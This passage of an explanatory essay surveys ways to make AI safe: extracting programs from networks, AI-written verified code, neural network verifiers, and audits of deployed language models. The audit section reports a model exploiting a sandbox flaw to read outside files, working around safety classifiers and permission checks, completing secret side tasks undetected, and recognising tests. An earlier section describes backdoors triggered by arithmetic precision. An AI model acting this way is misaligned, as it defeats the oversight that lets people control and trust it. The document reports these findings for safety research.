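| Fours | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

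The researchers then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and added invariants, including one that gives the value of the carry at each step. The verifier proved that the program always gives the same result as Dafny's built-in addition. Tegmark told his audience that the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever", but the theorem covers only ten-digit binary inputs. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of such inputs, few enough for a computer to test every one.

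The theorem is also about the program, and nobody proved that the network gives the same outputs. That doesn't matter if the program replaces the network. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, pointed out that the proof needed a definition of correct addition, which Dafny already had.

### How far extraction has got

The whole process was automatic except for the Dafny proof. The software looked for the smallest network that could do a task perfectly. It then simplified the weights, since many different sets compute the same function, and rounded those that were almost whole numbers. Finally, it grouped the network's states into bits or integers and searched for formulas.

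Michaud and colleagues tried this on 62 tasks and got a correct program for 32. They had already dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed at the extraction step. They also gave examples of each task to GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, and asked it to write the program directly. It solved 30 tasks but failed 13 of the 32 that extraction had solved. A current model would probably do much better.

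The networks were tiny. None of the 32 successes had a state of more than seven numbers. The method also failed on some small networks, including those for addition in every base from 3 to 7, which had a state of two numbers. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula fitted. In others, such as finding the most common digit, the network stored information in continuous quantities, but the method assumes a limited number of distinct states.

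Some of the extracted programs are correct but odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each new number, and then subtracts the result from 884 to get its answer. A verifier could easily check this, but in a longer program such quirks would make it hard for a person to see what the network had learned.

Most current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to small transformers trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the steps inside a transformer. They first translate the whole network into a RASP program, which is exact if they can replace each of the network's normalising steps with a simpler linear one. They then delete every part of the program that makes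 little difference to the output.

Pruning the translated code is essential. The full translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. After pruning, only three lines remained, which count each character and choose the one with the highest count.

Huang and colleagues recovered programs for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 artificial languages. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. When a network couldn't handle the longer inputs, extraction failed too, which suggests that the network had never learned a compact general method. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of test inputs, so a successful program can still disagree with its network on up to one input in ten.

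Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extracted Python programs from a transformer they designed to be readable. They roughly matched the results of Michaud and colleagues on shared tasks and added some tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Their models were also small, and they left larger ones to future work.

### AI that writes the program and the proof

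Progress has been faster where an AI writes verified code directly. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding, where someone describes a program in plain English and accepts what the AI produces. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications to test it. A model received a specification and had to write both the code and the proof. If the checker rejected its answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

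The headline success rates, which Tegmark quoted in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model did noticeably worse:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

These figures are from September 2025, so current models would almost certainly score higher. On an older and easier test, where the model only has to make existing code pass the verifier, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in just over a year, although the 96% again combines several models.

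The tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues also had to block ways of cheating, such as inserting a command that makes the checker assume what it should prove. They inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language.

Researchers have also begun to test models on larger codebases. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs this benchmark with Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project.

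All of this is good evidence that AI can write a verified program when someone supplies the specification. But none of these tasks starts from a trained network, so they are not evidence that AI can turn what a network has learned into such a program.

### What the Bun rewrite had to work from

Rewriting conventional software, meanwhile, now takes much less work. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and until 2026 most of it was written in the programming language Zig. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after releasing it. The Rust compiler rejects most such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

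He estimates that a small team would have needed a year, which might have been optimistic. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, engineers who expected a rewrite to take nine months could end up spending more than two years on it because the original kept gaining features that the new version also needed.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he set many copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. One copy translated each file, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. One reviewer found code that released memory while another library was still using it, an error the Rust compiler had not caught. Further rounds fixed the compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. By July the Rust version appeared to be running on millions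 of devices, as Willison (2026) inferred from file names inside Anthropic's coding tool.

This weakens one of Beckert and colleagues' 2016 arguments against starting again, since the work took days instead of a year. Sumner also kept the new code as close as possible to the old, so his team's knowledge of Bun stayed useful. But he didn't prove the new code correct. He relied on Rust's compiler, AI reviewers and a test suite with about a million assertions.

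The speed depended on having the old program. Every new file had an original to follow, and reviewers could check one against the other. The tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on both versions. Sumner never had to write down everything Bun should do, because the old code and its tests already specified most of it.

A trained network can fill part of this role because it can produce an answer for any input, and so as many test cases as anyone wants. But unlike the answers in Bun's tests, which its developers had decided were right, a network's answers include its mistakes, and a program that matches them perfectly will repeat those mistakes.

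A network is much less useful as a text to translate. Sumner could split the job into 1,448 files because people had written Bun that way, but a network has no such files. A faithful translation may also help little by itself, as the 16-million-line program from Huang and colleagues shows. Guaranteeing that a shorter program agrees with the network on every input would require a proof about the network, which the rewrite was supposed to avoid.

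None of this matters if the specification is complete, as it was for addition. The proof then shows that the program is correct regardless of where it came from, and the network is only a source of ideas. Extraction is most attractive for tasks that people can specify exactly but for which only a network has learned a good method.

### How much of a network could become a program?

Mayer objected in 2023 that the algorithms people could extract were very simple and that interpretability lagged far behind what models could do. Extraction results since then support him. The 2026 methods handle transformers as well as recurrent networks, but they still work on small models trained for a single task, while the models people use write software and hold conversations. Mayer also feared that success would be dangerous, because readable versions of advanced algorithms would help people build more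 capable AI.

Better tools might close that gap, but they wouldn't help with a skill that has no short program. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data covers such varied material, including grammar and knowledge of the world. But they think it may contain small programs for particular jobs, and there is some evidence for this. Other researchers have found a mechanism in real language models that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. Huang and colleagues extracted the same mechanism from a small network trained to copy strings.

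Tegmark's December 2023 talk offers an answer to the point about world knowledge. He predicted that the vast majority of a large model's parameters would turn out to store facts, not algorithms. Engineers could then move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that remained. His group had found a map of the world inside the language model Llama 2, so such models do store facts. That finding doesn't show that anyone can separate the facts from the rest, or that the rest is small. And a proof about the remaining program would not establish that the entries in the database are true.

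In the later talk, Tegmark replies more generally that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He says that cats can't write code at all, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, and an AI close to superintelligence should be able to turn much more of its knowledge into code. If Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark adds, we would ask him to code it and then verify the code, rather than put him at the controls.

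Tegmark calls this a conjecture, and nobody has tested it directly. The vericoding scores and the Bun rewrite show that AI is getting better at writing code, but a more capable model also knows more, so the share it can export could stay the same or shrink. A proper test would measure how much of each successive model's ability carries over to a program that runs without the model. The rocket is also a favourable example, because engineers can describe its motion with equations and say exactly where it should go.

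Even if the conjecture is true, developers would have to build the systems they most want to avoid deploying before they could replace them, because extraction would work best on the most capable networks. They would also have to trust those systems to export their knowledge honestly, because a proof covers only the harms that the specification rules out.

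## Third view: prove properties of the network as trained

Other researchers try to prove theorems about the network itself, directly from its trained weights. Most of these theorems are narrow, but they hold for every input they cover, and software can often prove them in seconds. Restricting the network with a gatekeeper or replacing it with a rewritten program does not provide such theorems.

### Bounding each unit and splitting into cases

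The theorems usually have the form "for every input in region A, the output lies in region B." For an image classifier, region A might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of full brightness at each pixel. Region B would then contain every output that gives the photograph's original label. Researchers call this property robustness.

The region contains too many pictures to test one at a time, so a verifier sends the whole region through the network at once. It computes lower and upper limits on each unit's value from the limits on the units before it. This method is called interval bound propagation.

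A very small network shows how it works and where it falls short. The input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*)

ReLU keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. At most one of the two terms can be positive, so *y* is the distance between *x* and 0.5, and it never exceeds 0.5. With interval bounds, the verifier proves only that *y* ≤ 1, because it limits each term to 0.5 separately and adds the two limits. This ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*, much as in Omohundro's example of *x* − *x*.

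The verifier can recover by splitting the input range at 0.5 and treating each half as a separate case:

| Range of *x* | First term | Second term | Proved limit on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

One split was enough here, but each further split can double the number of cases. Suppose a network contains *n* copies of this circuit, each with its own input, and the verifier has to prove that their total never exceeds *n*/2. If it leaves even one copy unsplit in some case, the limit for that case is too high by 0.5. It therefore has to split every copy, which produces 2ⁿ cases, or more than a million for 20 copies. A person would notice that the copies are independent and deal with them one by one. That shortcut is rarely available in a real network, where units share inputs and feed into one another,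 and the worst case remains exponential.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A verifier can keep two straight lines for each unit, one below its true output and one above, instead of two numbers. For *z* between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(*z*) is never above the line 0.5*z* + 0.25. This line gives an upper limit of 0.5*x* for the first term and 0.5 − 0.5*x* for the second. When the verifier adds them, *x* cancels out and the upper limit is 0.5, without any splits.

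The lines are still approximations. At *z* = 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.25, although the unit outputs 0, and gaps like this accumulate from layer to layer. The strongest verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with splitting, and split only the cases that the bounds don't settle. They also search for counterexamples, because a single input that violates the property disproves it.

### Aircraft networks and the verification competition

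The field's founding success came in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues stated ten properties for the neural networks in ACAS Xu and checked them with a verifier called Reluplex. ACAS Xu advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Later work applied four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 verification problems.

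The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. These questions are now a standard test at an annual contest for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A deliberately simple entry that uses linear bounds but never splits proved only 54 of the 139, a rough indication of how much splitting contributes.

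The 2026 contest put 3,373 questions to 13 tools in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, answered 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Claude write the code. The contest has grown since 2025, when the main track had eight teams and 16 benchmarks, compared with 24 benchmarks in 2026 (the 2025 figures are from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Because the questions change, the share answered is a poor measure of year-to-year progress.

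The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show what kinds of property these tools can handle:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Limits on the scores in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming predictors | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |
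| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions nearly respect physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording keeps the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

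The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the contest, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. But each of these theorems covers only inputs close to one image, and in some of them only a single pixel may change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because a transformer combines its values in more complicated ways than a network built from ReLU units. They are harder even though the benchmark's proposers trained them with verification in mind, using few layers and replacing the usual normalisation step with a simpler one.

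The drone benchmark is most like the water tank because its theorems are about systems controlled by a network. If the controller keeps the system stable, no gatekeeper has to intervene. The theorems still require a world model, which in this case is another small network trained to imitate the drone's motion.

Another entrant, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 vision-transformer properties. This is hard to confirm, because the organisers count a "proved" answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where counterexamples were easy to find. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94.

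In this respect a verifier's "proved" is weaker than a proof about seL4, because most of these verdicts depend on a large, complicated program having no bugs. Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal verifiers that output a checkable proof.

All the networks in the table take inputs of a fixed size, but a language model may have to read a text of any length. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies when interval bounds remain useful for models that read such a text one token (roughly, a word) at a time and update a running state. In one favourable type, the model multiplies each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds something new. If the factor is 0.9 and each addition is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the uncertainty settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 either way, however long the text.

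Other models rotate their state as they update it, which can make the method fail completely. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which the true state shrinks to about 85% of its size at each step, while the box of interval bounds around it grows by 20%. After enough steps the bounds are useless, even though the model is stable. Their tests used small models, but they show that the choice of architecture can determine whether a verifier can succeed at all.

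### Real numbers and the arithmetic computers use

Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually store these numbers in floating point, often with 32 bits each, and round the result of almost every operation. A theorem that is true of a network in real arithmetic can therefore be false in floating point.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use, defined as *x*/(|*x*| + 1). For real numbers, it never decreases as *x* grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 when *x* is 15 and about 0.93749994 when *x* is 15.000003. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it means that a proof that the function never decreases for real numbers doesn't hold for the code that runs.

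Rounding also makes the order of operations matter, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. The same weights can therefore compute slightly different functions on different machines.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger was the computer's arithmetic rather than anything in the input. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one level of precision and 0.11% at another. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed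 the backdoor that depended on precision. They conclude that a verifier must account for the machine that will run the network. They also proved that interval bounds are reliable if the machine always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules.

These networks were built to deceive. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether rounding matters for ordinary ones by examining a verifier that uses a single number, *L*, as an upper limit on how quickly the winning label's lead over another label can change as the image changes. If the lead is 2 and *L* is 5, a change of size 0.3 to the image can reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the label is safe. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search found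 none at the sizes people care about, between 0.14 and 0.3.

Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. This barely changed the network's accuracy, but the verifier's guarantees were false for at least 24 of 9,549 handwritten digits. On a harder set of colour photographs, they were false for at least 370 images, or 7.9% of those the verifier had approved. To fix this, Murray calculates how large the rounding error could be and requires a correspondingly larger lead. A theorem prover has checked the mathematics, but the program that applies it is written in unverified Python.

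Another way to deal with rounding would be to verify the code that runs the network, as Cuoq did for PolarSSL. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers and 912 small C programs whose correct verdicts they mostly knew in advance. On average the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

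Rounding seems to be a small problem for an engineer who trains a network and keeps control of it. It is more serious for anyone who downloads weights from a stranger, because the stranger may have chosen them to exploit rounding errors that the verifier doesn't account for.

### Using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof

The verifiers in the competition use no information about how a network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability might supply that information, and in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random starting point. On average they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

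Gross and colleagues set out to prove that a given model is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. This is more ambitious than proving robustness around one image, because it covers everything the model could receive. Each proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design, and the calculation itself, carried out on one model's weights. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

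The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The researchers chose four numbers because that was the most they could check this way.

To do better, they worked out how the models find the largest number. Each model has a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets in the answer. The weight rises steeply with the number's size, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49. The model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

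This explanation allows a much shorter proof. The attention layer produces a weighted average, so if the model picks the largest number over each smaller number separately, it also picks it over any mixture of them. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has a special role in the calculation) and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and it still proves an average accuracy of at least 95%. The proven accuracy is lower than the actual accuracy because the proof counts a model as wrong wherever the argument doesn't show that it is right.

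Gross and colleagues then tried 100 still shorter strategies, for a total of 102. These avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They handle parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each part:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat parts separately, with a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
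| Treat parts separately, without that correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also use a crude approximation for one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The correction in the third row deals with the same problem as the two ReLU terms. Suppose one part of a model contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is either 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately uses *y* = 0 for the first and *y* = 10 for the second, and gets −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before looking for the worst case. This roughly doubled the accuracy they could prove, with almost no extra computation.

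Across all the strategies, shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network and usually gave weaker bounds. One shortcut is to treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for models where this approximation was more accurate. A bound can therefore test an explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something important will support only a weak bound.

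### Small errors that nobody can explain

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found was what they call "compounding structureless error." The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. In the final product, the effect of a number's size is about 620 times as strong as the next-largest component, so a proof can ignore the other components and allow for a small error.

Simplifying each matrix before multiplying them would take less computation. Each simplification causes only a small error, but the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy theorem useless. The researchers saw that the errors mostly did not reinforce one another, but they had no explanation for this shorter than doing the full multiplication.

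Suppose a network has 100 unexplained terms, each of which moves an answer by 0.01 up or down. If the directions are unrelated, the total will usually be around 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the directions has to allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, errors from one layer also pass through the next, so the gap between the usual error and the proven limit can widen with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors stay small. If they are right, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle.

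They suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour instead of the worst case. This draws on a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu to formalise the habit of treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Presuming that the 100 terms are independent gives an answer near 0.1, but this is an estimate that new information can overturn. It would be least reliable if someone had chosen the weights or inputs to make the errors line up.

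Some verifiers already offer this weaker kind of guarantee. NNV and its successor n2v, both Vanderbilt University tools in the 2026 competition, can use a statistical method called conformal prediction. It runs the network on a sample of inputs and calculates a range for the output. The output for a new input drawn in the same way has only a small, stated probability of falling outside that range. Ladner and colleagues note that this method copes better with large networks than exact methods do. But the guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

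*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related compromise to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The method estimates how much the model's output can change when its input changes slightly, then multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the guarantees held in all 450 checks, whereas some were false with a smaller factor. Because the factor was chosen by testing, this is good evidence for the guarantees but not a proof. The larger factor also reduced the share of GPT-2's predictions that the method could certify, from 54% to 40% at one size of input change.

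### What a narrow theorem is worth

The best argument for this approach is that it applies to the weights people will actually use. A gatekeeper's proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't show whether the network is any good. A proof about a rewritten program applies only once someone has managed to rewrite the network. Where neither is practical, a theorem about the existing network may be the only kind of proof available.

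Such a theorem can be useful even if it leaves out most of what people care about, as Cuoq's result about PolarSSL was. A proof that a collision-avoidance network stays within a limit covers every state in a continuous range, which no number of simulated flights can do. Most of the specification for robustness also already exists, although it covers little of what a chatbot should do.

A failed attempt at a proof can be just as informative if the verifier finds a counterexample, which gives engineers a specific input to study and perhaps use to correct the network. In the 2026 competition, more than a third of the winner's answers were counterexamples.

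Automatic verifiers also avoid much of the manual work that PikeOS required, because bound propagation needs no human help once someone has specified the property. Further training changes the weights and invalidates the old theorem, but engineers can run the verifier again overnight. Compact proofs can't yet be automated this way for a new kind of network, because someone first has to work out how it computes its answers. But Gross and colleagues found that one explanation worked for all 151 of their models, so they didn't have to start again each time the weights changed.

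## Fourth view: audit the deployed model instead of proving it safe

There are no comparable theorems about the large language models that write software and hold conversations. Companies still release these models, based on audits that test the finished model, probe its internals and review its behaviour. These audits produce evidence rather than proof.

The main advantage of an audit is that it doesn't require a complete specification, because auditors can often recognise a fault that nobody thought to rule out. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how researchers noticed this and traced it to particular training data. An audit also examines the whole model that people will use, on similarly open-ended tasks, and can find specific faults for developers to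 fix.

### Three objections to relying on proof

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained his doubts about proof in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He has maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing library that he says around a million developers use. A programmer states a property that should always hold, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and the library searches for an input that breaks it, mostly by trying random ones. The programmer doesn't have to write a full specification first. An auditor can work the same way, for example by checking whether a model ever deletes files the user asked it to keep.

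His first objection is that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a useful model. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, which he considers far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The 2026 verification competition mostly supports him, since its largest network had 138 million parameters and the theorems about it covered only small changes to particular images. He also says a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers. That goes too far, because in Murray's tests on ordinarily trained networks, rounding mattered only for minute changes to the input.

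Hatfield-Dodds also criticises the framework of world model, specification and verifier, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Developers still have to convince everyone else that the world model is close enough to reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that each sequence is safe for people. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what all of human DNA does.

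Omohundro's list of permitted sequences avoids modelling the biology but leaves the judgement to a biosafety board, which is roughly what Hatfield-Dodds means by moving the problem. A world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, but nobody knows how to write down most of the assumptions for a general assistant.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to plans to have AI write verified software and deploy it in place of a network. He likes such software and would use it wherever it performs better. But he doesn't expect explicit programs to beat machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using networks for some jobs, and someone will have to deal with the risks. The recent successes in AI-written code don't settle this, because they involve tasks that people could already specify or had already programmed. He also thinks that restricting AI to being a tool is unstable,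 because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

Hatfield-Dodds still wants to use verification alongside other methods. His objections are good reasons to doubt that proof alone can make a general-purpose model safe, but they don't establish that audits can.

### What an audit includes

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, describes an audit in more than 200 pages. The two products share the same weights. Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available to vetted users.

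Much of the audit is about whether the model is misaligned, meaning it tends to act in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic ran the model through simulated situations and scored its behaviour automatically. Researchers also examined its internal activity and reviewed its training for cheating and lying. Other tests measured how well it could evade safeguards if it tried. Anthropic monitored the model while Anthropic staff used it, and outside partners tested it separately.

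The results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. An outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it. During internal use, it sometimes worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

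Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) turns such evidence into a judgement about risk through a chain of numbered claims. These are a little like the lemmas of a proof, except that each comes with a degree of likelihood. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to be present without anyone knowing. Four arguments support it. Experience with earlier models and the results of the audit each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

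Combining two ratings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the four arguments behind them don't all rely on the same mistaken assumption. A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them could weaken several of the arguments at once. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

### Translating internal activity into words

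A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and auditors read it, but the model can also work things out internally. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such internal reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors therefore have more reason to examine the activations inside the network.

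Researchers once hoped to explain a network's internal workings completely, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare to reading a computer program. One obstacle is superposition, the overlap of features that Olah described, because it can produce a large weight between two features that are never active together. Someone reading the weights would mistake it for a working part of the program, although it contributes nothing useful. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a one-layer transformer because nobody had yet identified specific examples of such weights in a trained transformer and linked them to its performance.

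Anthropic's interpretability team has now shifted most of its attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools that do this in its production monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

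One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study. The second receives a set of activations from the first and describes them in ordinary English. The third tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

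The description can still contain false statements, and it sometimes mentions phrases that never appeared in the model's input. Those errors are easy to catch, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

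Even so, these descriptions have alerted auditors that a model may recognize their tests. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, 16% of the descriptions contained signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this in its reasoning. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a later audit, of Mythos 5.2, linked such awareness to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts.

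### How much a clean test record can establish

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing finds real faults. They object that it can't show that rare faults are rare enough, and the arithmetic supports them.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and auditors run *n* independent tests that resemble those uses. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, this comes to about 5%. If all 10,000 tests go well, the auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. More generally, the limit is about 3/*n*:

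| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

The same formula shows how little the million-mile car trial from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* establishes. A car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The trial therefore supports a rate below one failure per million miles with only 63% confidence, and a rate below three per million with 95% confidence.

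Real tests also don't meet the formula's assumptions. If auditors write 10,000 variations on ten situations, they may learn little more than they would from ten tests. People may come to use the model in situations the auditors didn't test, and a powerful AI may change the world it operates in. The formula doesn't apply when attackers are searching for a failure, because one bad input in a trillion is enough for an attacker who can find it.

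Auditors can reply that they search for failures too. They start where they expect trouble instead of drawing situations at random, so they may find a one-in-a-billion failure within a few hundred attempts. This is a strong argument for using audits to find faults, but such a search doesn't yield a failure rate. When it finds nothing, there may be no failures to find, or the auditors may have looked in the wrong place.

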